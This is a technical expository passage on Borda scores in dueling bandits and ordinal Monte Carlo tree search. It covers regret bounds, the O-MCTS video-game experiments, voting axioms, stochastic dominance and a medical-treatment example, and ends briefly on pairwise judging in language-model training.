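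Jamieson and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in two collections of web-search data, where the best ranking method stood out after comparison with a small, well-chosen set of rivals. Their algorithm plays all the remaining actions against the same random opponent in each round. It drops an action if its average is clearly too low, or if it does clearly worse than another action against the few opponents on which the two differ most. The second test can drop the better action, because many small differences in the other direction can outweigh the few large ones. The lower bound implies that no algorithm can rule this out with few comparisons unless it makes an assumption about the win probabilities.

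### When every duel has a cost

Sample counts are the right measure if trials are free until the learner makes a final choice. A website that shows users poor results while it learns pays for every trial, and regret measures that cost. If the learner plays x against y, its Borda regret for the round is

B(a*) − ½·[B(x) + B(y)].

Playing the Borda winner against itself costs nothing, but also reveals nothing.

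Under this measure, the random-opponent method keeps adding regret even after the learner knows which action is best. In the three-action example, playing the best action, b, against a random opponent loses 0.0975 per round on average. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, point out that ordinary bandit algorithms would keep the total regret over T rounds to about √T if only the first action counted. When both actions count, the random opponents alone make the regret grow in proportion to T.

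The learner can avoid this by sampling for a while and then committing to one action. If it explores for N rounds, it loses at most about N. Each estimated score then has an error of about √(K/N), so the learner may lose that much in each remaining round, up to T·√(K/N) in total. The two losses are equal when N is K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order.

Saha, Koren and Mansour proved in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof divides the actions into a good half and a bad half. Two actions from the same half are evenly matched, and a good action beats a bad one with probability 0.9. One good action, unknown to the learner, instead beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε.

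Only duels between good and bad actions can reveal which action is best. The learner loses about 0.2 in each of these duels because one of the actions is already known to be bad, and it needs about K/ε² of them to detect the difference. A learner that skips them loses about ε per round, or εT in total. Setting ε = (K/T)^(1/3) makes both losses on the order of K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

An ordinary bandit has no such conflict, since the learner can compare two good actions by trying only those two. Its regret grows as √(KT). With ten actions and a million rounds, the formulas give about 21,500 for Borda regret and 3,200 for an ordinary bandit, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the best action leads all others by a fixed gap Δ, the rates are K/Δ² for Borda regret and K/Δ for an ordinary bandit. With only two actions the difference disappears, because the only informative duel is between those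 two.

Saha and colleagues obtained the matching upper bound even for preferences that change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner draws both actions from the same probabilities q. It shifts q towards actions that have done well, while keeping some chance of trying every action. If action i beats action j, it credits i with 1/[K·q(i)·q(j)]. Wins in rarer pairings therefore count for more, which keeps the estimates unbiased. With K = 10 actions, a win in a pairing that comes up 2% of the time counts as 5. These estimates use the form of the score that includes an action's comparison with itself.

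### Regret bounds since 2020

Later work kept the exponent of two thirds in new settings. Wu and colleagues consider lists too long for the learner to try every action. Each pair of items has d known features, such as the genres of two films, and the win probability depends on a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the d weights instead of every item's score, so d replaces K in the bound. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) uses a related model in which the unknown weights form a low-rank matrix, and its algorithm again explores for a time proportional to T^(2/3) before committing.

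In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024), the learner must track a Borda winner that changes over time. If the T rounds split into L stable phases of equal length, applying the basic rate to each phase gives a total of L·K^(1/3)·(T/L)^(2/3), or (LK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Suk and Agarwal achieve this rate without telling the algorithm when the changes occur or how many there are. They also ignore changes that do no real harm, starting a new phase only once every action has accumulated substantial regret over some interval of rounds.

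Their analysis uses a weighted Borda score, which gives opponents unequal weights when averaging win probabilities. Putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner turns Borda regret into regret measured against that winner. The weighted score also suits the rock-paper-scissors player described earlier, who knows that an opponent usually plays scissors.

Akash and colleagues present a learner that does not need to know in advance whether preferences are fixed. It can enter more than two actions in a round, and sees only the winner. It first assumes that preferences are fixed and eliminates weak actions, while checking whether the results drift more than chance would explain. If they do, it switches permanently to a method designed for changing preferences. The upper bounds are within a factor of K of the lower bounds.

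| Setting | Borda regret, without logarithmic factors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best action leads by a fixed gap Δ | K/Δ² | Saha and colleagues |
| Arbitrary changes in preferences | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Saha and colleagues |
| Pairs described by d features | d^(2/3)·T^(2/3) | Wu and colleagues |
| L significant changes of winner | (LK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Suk and Agarwal |
| Unknown whether preferences are fixed: if they are | K² + K·Σ 1/Δᵢ² | Akash and colleagues |
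| Unknown whether preferences are fixed: if they are not | K·√T + K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Akash and colleagues |

In the second row, the learner is compared with the single action that has the highest total score over all rounds. In the fourth, it is compared with whichever action is best at the time. In the fifth, Δᵢ is the gap between the best score and the score of action i.

### Outcomes on a shared scale

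Duels are unnecessary if every action produces an outcome on the same ordered scale. In *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback*, Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2018) study a learner that tries one action per round and sees a result such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" or "relevant". The learner estimates how often each action leads to each outcome, then computes the win probabilities with the formula from the first section. Each trial of an action therefore improves the estimates of its win probabilities against all other actions.

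Even so, the regret grows with 1/Δ² in the worst case. One of Xu and colleagues' test cases, with three actions and four outcome levels, shows why. Action 1 always reaches level 3, action 2 reaches level 2 or 4 with equal probability, and action 3 reaches levels 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | – | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.6250 |
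| Action 2 | 0.500 | – | 0.675 | 0.5875 |
| Action 3 | 0.250 | 0.325 | – | 0.2875 |

Actions 1 and 2 are evenly matched, so they differ only in their results against action 3. The learner must keep trying action 3, although it is clearly the worst, to find out which of the other two is better.

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, does not do this often enough. It draws a plausible set of outcome probabilities for each action and plays the action with the highest Borda score under that draw. It did well at first in this test case because it avoided action 3, but its regret grew as a power of T over a long run. It performed well on real web-search data, and Xu and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare in practice.

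The alternative, Borda-UCB, keeps regret to the order of K·log T/Δ² when all the gaps equal Δ. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated score and finds the action with the highest total. An action's bonus depends on how often the learner has tried that action, plus the average of the same quantity for its rivals. If the action with the highest total is not among those tried most often, the learner tries every action that has had fewer trials than the most-tried ones. This gives poor actions enough trials to serve as reliable opponents.

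### Tree search with Borda scores

A game-playing program makes this kind of choice at every position it considers. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the Go program AlphaGo used, builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are actions. In each iteration, the program follows promising branches from the current position until it reaches a position with an untried action. It adds a node for that action, plays random moves from there to the end of the game or to a depth limit, and passes the result back to every node along the path.

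The usual rule for choosing a branch is the UCT formula. At a node that the search has visited n times, it selects the action a with the highest value of

X̄(a) + 2C·√(2·ln n / n(a)),

where X̄(a) is the average reward after a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and C controls the amount of exploration. With C = 1/√2, suppose a node has had 100 visits. An action with 50 tries and an average of 0.6 has a total of 1.21, and one with 5 tries and an average of 0.4 has a total of 2.32. The search picks the second to learn more about it. As the number of tries grows, the bonus shrinks and the average matters more.

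In 2019 Joppen and Fürnkranz replaced X̄(a) with B(a), left the rest of the formula unchanged, and called the result Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search (O-MCTS). They made the change partly for the properties mentioned in the first section and partly because standard search is often too cautious.

Their example is a platform game in which a character can jump over a deadly gap or stand still. Suppose death is worth 0, standing still 0.6 and a successful jump 0.8, and 70% of jumps succeed. Jumping averages 0.56, so standard search selects standing still, and the character never advances. Jumping gives a better outcome than standing still 70% of the time, so O-MCTS selects jumping.

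The designer chose the values 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and raising the value of a successful jump to 0.9 would reverse the standard search's decision. Such changes don't affect O-MCTS, but it also ignores the size of the differences between outcomes, which may be meaningful. It would accept the same 30% risk whether failure meant losing a few points or ending the game, as long as failure ranked below standing still. Joppen and Fürnkranz therefore say that the right criterion depends on the problem.

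### Comparing stored outcomes

To compute B(a), the search keeps a table at each node of how often each action has led to each outcome. Dividing the counts for a by n(a) gives estimates of P(o|a), and the formula from the first section converts these into a win probability for every pair of actions. This is equivalent to comparing each stored outcome of a with each stored outcome of b, counting ties as half. Ten playouts after a and ten after b give 100 comparisons, but these are not independent, so they give less information than 100 separate duels. Each action needs at least one playout before the search can compare it with the others.

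Recomputing everything after every playout would be slow, so Joppen and Fürnkranz update the estimates step by step. The program stores, for each action, how many of its outcomes fell below each level. When a new playout after a ends in outcome o, the new estimate for each rival b is

new P(a≻b) = α · old P(a≻b) + (1−α) · [ P(outcome below o | b) + ½·P(o | b) ],

where α is the old number of playouts for a divided by the new number.

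Suppose that a has had four playouts and P(a≻b) is 0.50. The fifth playout's outcome is better than 80% of b's stored outcomes and equal to another 10%, so the bracket is 0.85. With α = 4/5, the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.57, and P(b≻a) falls to 0.43. A result for one action therefore changes the scores of all its rivals at that node, whereas an average reward changes only for the action just tried.

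This dependence on rivals creates a weakness in the exploration bonus that O-MCTS takes from UCT. The bonus counts only the playouts of a, but an estimate of B(a) is also uncertain when a's rivals have had few playouts. In the test case with three actions and four levels, a search that soon neglects the worst action may keep the other two in the wrong order for a long time. Borda-UCB has a bonus designed for this problem. Joppen and Fürnkranz tested O-MCTS experimentally but did not prove a regret bound for it.

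### The earlier preference-based search

In *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a year before O-MCTS, Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz tried using duels directly in tree search. Their method assumes that the program can only compare two final positions, so one playout on its own is useless. At every node, the search therefore selects two actions with a dueling bandit algorithm, follows both, and compares the results.

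Following two branches at every node makes each iteration grow exponentially with depth. A path through n nodes in standard search becomes a subtree of 2ⁿ − 1 nodes with 2ⁿ⁻¹ playouts. At a depth of ten, that means 1,023 nodes and 512 playouts, while standard search needs one playout. The method also needs more trials at each node, since ten actions form 45 pairs, whereas O-MCTS can make a first estimate for all ten after ten playouts.

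O-MCTS avoids both drawbacks by assuming that all outcomes lie on one ordered scale, so the program can store a result and compare it later with results from other iterations. The preference-based search works without this assumption, so it can handle final positions that are incomparable or preferences that form a cycle.

### The video-game experiment

Joppen and Fürnkranz compared the methods on seven games from the General Video Game AI framework, which gives programs a common interface to many simple video games and a simulator for trying out moves. After playing all the available games themselves, they chose ones they thought the algorithms could solve. In Zelda, for example, the player has to find a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing monsters. In Boulderchase, the player digs through sand to collect ten diamonds while being chased by monsters.

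The experiments compared O-MCTS with standard search, preference-based search and two other variants. MixMax aims to reduce excessive caution by valuing each action at a quarter of its best reward so far plus three quarters of its average reward. Normalized search rescales the rewards at each node using the lowest and highest rewards seen there. For the methods that need numerical rewards, lost games received values in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, unfinished games in the middle third and won games in the top third, with the game score determining the position within each third.

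Each program could call the simulator 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 times, and combining these four budgets with seven games gave 28 problems. On each problem, every algorithm played 40 games with each of 36 settings, which combined nine values of C with four playout lengths. The five algorithms played 201,600 games in total. YOLOBOT, a specialized program that had won several competitions in the framework, played another 1,120 for comparison.

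The table gives each method's average rank and average win rate over the 28 problems, using the method's best setting for each problem.

| Method | Average rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| O-MCTS | 1.9 | 82.1% |
| YOLOBOT | 3.0 | 72.1% |
| Standard search | 3.1 | 80.6% |
| Normalized search | 3.1 | 81.0% |
| Preference-based search | 4.3 | 67.4% |
| MixMax | 5.7 | 57.2% |

O-MCTS ranked significantly better than the other four search variants at the 99% level, but it won hardly more games than standard search. Its win rate was higher than standard search's on seven problems, lower on six and equal on fifteen, and on all fifteen ties it had the higher average game score. In Whackamole, where the player collects mushrooms while avoiding a cat, both methods won every game at the largest budget, but O-MCTS averaged 72.5 points and standard search 44.4. O-MCTS therefore ranked better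 largely because it collected more points in games that both methods could win. In the recorded games, too, O-MCTS went for points more often, while standard search tended to play safe.

O-MCTS lost most clearly in Boulderchase at the largest budget, where it won 62.5% of games, compared with 75% for standard search and 82.5% for both normalized and preference-based search. With 500 simulator calls, it also won less often than standard search in Zelda (62.5% against 75%) and in Jaws, a submarine game (85% against 90%). Its gains in win rate were most consistent in Chase, a game about catching fleeing animals, where it beat standard search at all four budgets. At the smallest budget, though, YOLOBOT won 90% of Chase games, compared with 40% for O-MCTS.

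### How far the experiment goes

Choosing the best setting separately for each problem makes every search method look better than it would in ordinary use. If all 36 settings had a true win rate of 50%, the best of them would typically win about 67% of its 40 games by luck. The five search methods had the same number of settings, so this need not favour one over another, but YOLOBOT had no settings to tune and did not get this benefit. Joppen and Fürnkranz also ranked every setting across all 28 problems together, and the fourteen best were all versions of O-MCTS, so the advantage of O-MCTS in rank does not depend on tuning each problem separately.

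A more serious limitation is that the budget counted calls to the simulator rather than time. Computing Borda scores took 3 to 20 times as long as computing averages, depending on the number of actions and outcomes. The extra computation matters little when the simulator is slow, as it was in these games. With a fast simulator, standard search could run many more playouts in the same time, and the experiment does not show which method would then do better.

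The results also depend on how the experimenters converted game outcomes into numbers. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that standard search might have done better with another scale. They regard the need to find a good scale as a weakness of standard search, which is fair when nobody knows a good scale but less fair when a designer can test several.

The tests also did not isolate which property of the Borda score helped. The closest was the test of normalized search, which gives standard search a local range from 0 to 1 at each node. It performed about the same as the ordinary version, which suggests that a fixed range alone does not explain the gain. Replacing each reward with its rank among all outcomes at the node, and then averaging the ranks, would have shown whether ignoring the distances between rewards was enough or whether comparing each action equally with every rival also mattered.

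### After 2019

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz extended the approach to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They adapted Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and its neural-network version to rewards that have only an order. On several standard test problems, the ordinal algorithms performed about as well as the numerical ones.

Theory for multi-step decisions came later. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, consider a learner that chooses two actions in each state, sees which one wins, and moves to a new state that may depend on the pair. For example, the two products a shopping site shows a customer can affect what the customer looks at next. With H steps per episode, S states, K actions and T episodes, they prove that the best achievable regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to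 logarithmic factors, when the learner knows the transition probabilities and T is at least SK.

If the chosen pair had no effect on the next state, H² would replace H³. The extra factor of H^(1/3), which is 3 for an episode of 27 steps, appears because a duel that identifies the Borda winner may also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. In this model the comparison takes place in each state, whereas O-MCTS compares the final results of playouts.

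Tsuchiya and colleagues add up the losses from all the states in an episode, so a difference of 0.1 in Borda score counts the same in every state. Joppen and Fürnkranz had warned against this kind of comparison between positions. Beating weak alternatives in one state can earn the same score as beating strong ones in another, and they count equally in the sum.

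## 2019: dominance, symmetry and bounds as reasons to treat the score as a value

In their 2019 paper on tree search, Joppen and Fürnkranz list three properties that they think justify using the Borda score as a value estimate:

- B(a) = 1 exactly when a beats every other action with certainty.
- B(a) = 0 exactly when a loses to every other action with certainty.
- Two actions with the same distribution of outcomes have the same score.

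Later in the paper they add that every score lies between 0 and 1. All of this is true, but it is a weak case for the Borda score in particular, because another score built from the same win probabilities has all these properties and ranks some actions differently. They leave out a more useful property of the Borda score. One action always scores higher than another if it is at least as likely to reach or exceed each outcome level, and more likely to do so for at least one.

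### Proofs of the listed properties

B(a) is always between 0 and 1, and the other proofs use this bound. In the first section's formula for P(a≻b), the bracket for each outcome is the chance that b does worse plus half the chance of a tie, so it is between 0 and 1. P(a≻b) is an average of these brackets, weighted by how likely a is to reach each outcome, and B(a) is an average of win probabilities, so both are also between 0 and 1.

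An average of numbers that are at most 1 equals 1 only when all of them equal 1. So B(a) = 1 means that P(a≻b) = 1 for every rival b. By the same reasoning, the bracket must equal 1 for every outcome that a can reach, which means that b always does worse than that outcome, even when it is a's worst. A score of 1 therefore requires a's worst outcome to be better than the best outcome of every rival, and any action that meets this condition scores 1. Reversing the order of the outcomes proves the property for 0.

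For the third property, suppose a and a′ have the same distribution of outcomes. Then they have the same win probability against any third action, because the formula uses the same numbers for both. The only other entries in their averages are their win probabilities against each other, P(a≻a′) and P(a′≻a). These are equal because swapping two independent draws from the same distribution does not change their joint distribution, and since they sum to 1, both are one half.

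### Why scores of 1 are rare

None of the three actions in the first section's example scores above 0.63, and few actions in real games come close to 1. Consider a game with only two outcomes, winning and losing. If a wins with probability p and b with probability q, the formula gives

P(a≻b) = ½ + ½(p − q).

A move that always wins scores only 0.75 if each rival wins half the time, and 0.55 if each rival wins 90% of the time. It scores 1 only if every rival always loses. By the same formula, Borda scores and average rewards rank the moves identically in a game with two outcomes, so the choice between them matters only with three or more.

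Estimated scores of 1 are common at the start of a search but mean little. If ten actions have had one playout each and the results all differ, the estimates are 1, 8/9, 7/9 and so on down to 0, whatever the true win probabilities are.

Even when the dominance property applies, it gives no reason to prefer Borda scores to average rewards when choosing an action. If a's worst outcome is better than the best outcome of every other action, a also has the highest average reward, as long as better outcomes get higher rewards. Actions with the same distribution of outcomes also have the same average reward, and average rewards stay between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

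The fixed range is useful in practice because Joppen and Fürnkranz add an exploration bonus to the score. Suppose a always earns 0.51 and b always earns 0.50. A search using averages and the usual exploration constant would still try b about 480 times in the first 1,000, because the bonus is much larger than the 0.01 gap. With Borda scores of 1 for a and 0 for b, it would try b only about 20 times. Rescaling rewards by the lowest and highest seen at the node would have the same effect until one playout after b ended at 0. The gap between 0.50 and 0.51 would then cover only about 2% of the rescaled range, while the Borda scores would stay at 1 and 0.

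### Stochastic dominance

Action a stochastically dominates action b if, for every outcome level, a is at least as likely as b to reach that level or better, and for at least one level it is more likely. This can hold even when their outcomes overlap, so it is met far more often than the condition for a score of 1.

To prove that a then has the higher Borda score, we number the levels from worst to best and define g(o) as the probability that a reaches level o or better minus the probability that b does. Under stochastic dominance, g(o) is never negative. We can turn b's distribution into a's by moving probability g(o) from level o−1 up to level o, for each level o above the worst.

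Crossing that step has two effects against a rival c. A tie at level o−1 becomes a win, and a loss to level o becomes a tie. Each is worth half a win, so

P(a≻c) − P(b≻c) = ½ Σ g(o) · [P(o−1|c) + P(o|c)].

No term in the sum is negative, so a does at least as well as b against every third action.

To compare a and b directly, let c be an independent copy of b. Then P(b≻c) is one half, so the formula gives the amount by which P(a≻b) exceeds one half. This amount is positive because of the term for the lowest level o where g(o) is above zero. At that level, a and b are equally likely to reach o−1 or better, but b is less likely than a to reach o or better. So b has a positive probability of landing exactly at o−1, which makes the term for o positive.

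As an earlier section showed, the difference between two Borda scores combines the direct contest with the comparisons against third actions. Here a is more likely than b to win the direct contest, and b does no better than a against any third action, so a always scores strictly higher.

Suppose a new version of b in the three-action example falls to level 2 instead of level 1 a tenth of the time. Its win probability against a rises from 0.36 to 0.38, because the two now sometimes tie at level 2. Its win probability against c stays at 0.90, and against the old version it is 0.505.

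De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013), in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence*, prove the step about third actions for continuous outcomes. They match the outcome distributions of a and b percentile by percentile. If a's outcome is at least as good as b's at every percentile, replacing b with a can't turn a win against a third action into a loss.

They also show that an action that stochastically dominates another can still lose to it more often than it wins when their outcomes depend on each other. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. Action x reaches levels 1, 2 and 4 in them, and y reaches levels 2, 3 and 1. Then x stochastically dominates y, but y does better in two of the three scenarios. If x reached level 3 instead of 4, the two would have identical distributions and y would still win two thirds of the time, so the symmetry property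 fails as well. O-MCTS avoids both problems because it treats the outcomes of different actions as independent. With the original levels, it would give x a win probability of 5/9.

### The voting axioms behind the list

Weak unanimity is the closest voting counterpart to the dominance property. In Chebotarev and Shamis's definition for choosing winners, an alternative must be the only winner if every individual comparison favours it. The dominance property also requires that this alternative, and no other, score exactly 1. This requirement cannot apply to a rule that produces only winners or a ranking.

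Every neutral method that uses only the pairwise matrix satisfies symmetry. If a and a′ have the same distribution of outcomes, exchanging their names leaves the matrix unchanged, so their scores stay the same. Neutrality means that exchanging the names also exchanges the scores, so the two scores must be equal.

Boundedness has no counterpart for rankings, because a ranking has no scale. Multiplying every Borda score by 100 would break the bound but would not change any decision that depends only on the order of the scores.

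The table adds three axioms that the 2019 list omits. Its last column tests a rival score, the mean of the squared win probabilities.

| Property of the score | Voting counterpart | In the 2019 paper | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 exactly when the action beats, or loses to, every rival with certainty | Weak unanimity | Listed | Satisfies |
| Equal for equal distributions of outcomes | Consequence of neutrality | Listed | Satisfies |
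| Between 0 and 1 | None, a choice of scale | Noted separately | Satisfies |
| Improving one comparison never lowers an action's rank and breaks ties in its favour | Strong monotonicity | Omitted | Satisfies |
| Equal for all actions if every pair is tied | Cancellation | Omitted | Satisfies |
| If two groups agree on the order of two actions, the combined group does too | Reinforcement | Omitted | Violates |

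The Borda score satisfies the condition in every row. For the last condition, Goto and Nakada note that wins minus losses, counted in votes, add up across separate electorates.

### A rival with the same properties

Suppose action x reaches level 5 with probability 0.6 and level 1 otherwise. Action y always reaches level 3, and action z reaches level 4 with probability 0.22 and level 2 otherwise. Then P(x≻y) = 0.6, P(x≻z) = 0.6 and P(y≻z) = 0.78.

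| | Win probabilities | Borda score | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| y | 0.40 and 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.384 |
| z | 0.40 and 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.104 |

The Borda score puts x first and the mean of squares puts y first, because the mean of squares equals the squared Borda score plus the variance of the action's win probabilities. Action x has no variance, while y gains 0.036 for doing much better against z than against x. There is no obvious reason to reward uneven results, but nothing in the 2019 list forbids it. Stochastic dominance does not exclude the mean of squares either. A dominant action does at least as well as the dominated one against every third action and wins their direct contest, so its mean of squares is also higher.

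The mean of squares belongs to a family that Chebotarev and Shamis call "lobby size scores". A method in this family counts the voters who prefer the alternative to each rival, applies a non-decreasing function to each count, and adds up the results. The Borda score is the case where the function is a straight line.

The reinforcement axiom rules out the mean of squares. The next table combines two groups of equal size, and its last two columns give the scores of x and y.

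| | P(x≻y) | P(x≻z) | P(y≻z) | Borda scores of x and y | Means of squares of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.500, 0.520 |
| Second group | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.260, 0.260 |
| Both groups | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.360, 0.325 |

Under the mean of squares, y scores higher than x in the first group and the same as x in the second, so reinforcement requires y to score higher overall. But x scores higher overall, because averaging the two groups evens out y's results and removes most of the bonus they gained from squaring.

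This argument works for voters but does not carry over directly to playouts. A search program pools the outcomes themselves, and then even the Borda score can violate reinforcement. Suppose one batch has five playouts per action, in which a reaches level 3 every time and b reaches levels 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2. In a second batch of the same size, a reaches levels 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and b reaches level 4 every time. Action a has a win probability of 0.60 in each batch but only 0.45 when the batches are pooled, because pooling also compares a's outcomes from the first batch with b's from the second, and a loses all of those comparisons.

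For a search program, therefore, axioms about a single table are the better reasons to reject the mean of squares. Bouyssou's independence of circuits and Villar's uniformity axiom both exclude it. Uniformity requires equal increases in a win probability to have equal effects. The mean of squares violates uniformity because raising a win probability from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.13 to its square, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.15.

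### Recoding the outcomes

Changing the values of the outcomes while keeping their order can change average rewards but not win probabilities. In the three-action example, each action has the highest average reward under some set of values that keeps the outcomes in order.

| Values of levels 1 to 5 | Average for a | Average for b | Average for c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.00 | a |
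| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.1 | 3.26 | 3.70 | 3.00 | b |
| 1, 2, 3.9, 4, 5 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.90 | c |

Unless one action stochastically dominates the other, recoding the levels can reverse the order of their averages. None of these three actions dominates another, so a designer who knows only the order of the levels has no basis for trusting any of the averages.

Borda scores agree with stochastic dominance whenever one action dominates another. When neither does, the ranking depends on a numerical scale built by pooling the outcomes of all the actions, with equal weight for each action. The value of an outcome is the share of the pool below it plus half the share at the same level. An action's average value on this scale is its Borda score in the form that includes a comparison with itself. In the example, levels 1 to 5 have the values 0.017, 0.100, 0.333, 0.650 and 0.900, so the averages are 0.580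 for a, 0.587 for b and 0.333 for c, as in the first section.

De Santis and colleagues describe the same idea in decision theory, where it is called the target-based approach. An investor who wants to buy a house at an uncertain price chooses the investment most likely to cover it. If the price is independent of the investment, the chance of covering it is an expected utility, with the price's distribution as the utility function. For a Borda score, the target is the outcome of a randomly chosen action. Unlike the house price, which matters to the investor for its own sake, this target depends on which actions are available.

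In 2019 Joppen and Fürnkranz argued that any assignment of numbers to ordered outcomes is arbitrary and adds bias. In a 2021 version of the paper, which drops the list of properties, they acknowledge that the Borda method brings "a fixed bias" of its own. The method's advantage is that a designer cannot change this bias by accident when choosing reward values.

### Why not compare two actions directly?

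A simpler approach is to compare two actions at a time, ignoring all others, and prefer the one more likely to give the better outcome. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, study such preferences when objects are assigned by lottery. These preferences also agree with stochastic dominance where it applies, but they can violate two axioms of expected utility theory, independence and transitivity.

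Independence requires that if you prefer a to b, you also prefer a coin toss between a and c to a coin toss between b and c. In the three-action example, a beats b with probability 0.64. But the coin toss between a and c beats the one between b and c with probability 0.46, because b beats c much more often than a does.

Transitivity can fail when there are at least four outcomes, according to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017). For example, suppose action 1 always reaches level 3, action 2 reaches level 4 with probability 0.4 and level 2 otherwise, and action 3 reaches level 4 with probability 0.6 and level 1 otherwise. Action 1 beats action 2 with probability 0.60, action 2 beats action 3 with probability 0.52, and action 3 beats action 1 with probability 0.60.

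Their Borda scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.54, so action 3 comes first and action 2 last. Scores can't form a cycle, and averages of them also satisfy independence while the pool stays fixed. But the pool may change, and if action 1 becomes unavailable, action 2 moves ahead of action 3.

### When the size of a difference matters

The score depends only on which result is larger, so it loses any information in the size of the difference. In the first section's example, one action earned 0.1, 1 and 0.1 and the other earned 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first action would still win only a third of the comparisons if its best result were 1,000 instead of 1. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe this as a difference between two ways of measuring error, one based on the size of a loss and the other on how often it happens.

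Averages are the better guide when outcomes are amounts that add up, such as money or points collected over many rounds. Someone who faces this choice a thousand times with the same odds will earn about 400 by always taking the first action, or about 300 by always taking the second. Win probabilities suit a single choice where all that matters is getting the better result. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) interprets them in terms of regret, so that you choose the option less likely to leave you wishing you had taken the other.

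Borda scores ignore how much better one outcome is than another, which can be dangerous in medicine. In their 2021 version, Joppen and Fürnkranz consider a treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. If the only alternative is no treatment, a program using Borda scores picks the treatment whenever it heals more than half of the patients, even if it kills 49% of them.

Averages avoid this only if the designer gives death a low enough value. Joppen and Fürnkranz tested four treatments, with death worth 0 and perfect health worth 1.

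| Treatment | Average wellbeing | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% perfect health, 20% death | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Small improvement, always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| No treatment, always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 20% perfect health, 80% death | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both methods rank highest the treatment that kills a fifth of the patients who receive it. In runs of 500 patients, with the settings that gave the highest wellbeing, the program using averages caused about 80 deaths and the one using Borda scores caused about 84.

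Joppen and Fürnkranz solve this by comparing the treatments in two stages. The first stage considers only whether patients survive, and drops any treatment that is significantly worse than the best one at keeping them alive. The second uses the full scale to choose among those that remain. With its best setting, this method resulted in about 2.4 deaths per 500 patients and an average wellbeing of 0.70, close to the 0.78 of the other two.

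They argue that no numerical reward can express this priority, because any number for death implies that enough healed patients make up for one death. That is true in general, but in this test, any value for death below −0.5 would have brought the first treatment's average below 0.7 and put the safe improvement first. The Borda score can't be fixed this way, because death is already the worst outcome and lowering its value further wouldn't change the scores.

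### Jumping or standing still

The platform game has the same structure as the medical example, but here Joppen and Fürnkranz want the program to take the risk. Standing still had the higher average reward, while a jump that succeeds 70% of the time had the higher Borda score.

The two methods give standing still different values. The designer's values of 0, 0.6 and 0.8 place it 75% of the way from death to a successful jump, so jumping is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The scale behind the Borda scores places it 43% of the way. Neither figure comes from the game. If the only aim is to reach the goal, standing still forever is as bad as dying, and the character should jump even at poor odds. If the player can wait for a safer moment, or has points to lose, 75% may be too low.

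The number of gaps matters too. A character who must cross ten gaps and survives each with probability 0.7 reaches the end only 3% of the time. If a search stops its playouts after a few moves, they may include just one gap, and its estimate for each jump then ignores the risk of later ones. This omission affects averages as well as Borda scores.

Borda scores favour the action that does better more often, which in the platform game happens to be the risky one. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) point out that the example can be inverted so that standard search makes the right choice and O-MCTS the wrong one. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.50, while a risky one earns 0.45 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The risky action averages 0.67 and its worst result is only slightly below the safe one, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so O-MCTS would choose the safe action.

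### Scores from different decisions

An extreme case shows why scores from different positions cannot be compared. Suppose that in one position, a always reaches level 2 and its only rival always reaches level 1. In a second position, b always reaches level 4 and its only rival always reaches level 5. Then a scores 1 and b scores 0, although b leads to a better outcome.

The best Borda score at a position does not measure the position's quality either. The scores at a position average one half, so the highest is always at least one half. If every move wins, they all score exactly one half, and the same is true if every move loses, so a program that used the best score as a position's value would rate these two positions equally.

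O-MCTS avoids this mistake because it passes only the outcomes of playouts between positions, not the scores. Average rewards, unlike the scores, have a fixed scale, so a program can store the value of one position and compare it with the value of any other.

The same limitation affects some methods for training language models. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write long research reports. The model writes eight answers to each question, another model judges them, and training reinforces those that did better than the rest of their group. In one of the methods they test, the judge compares every pair of answers, and each answer's reward is its win rate, which is its Borda score within the group.

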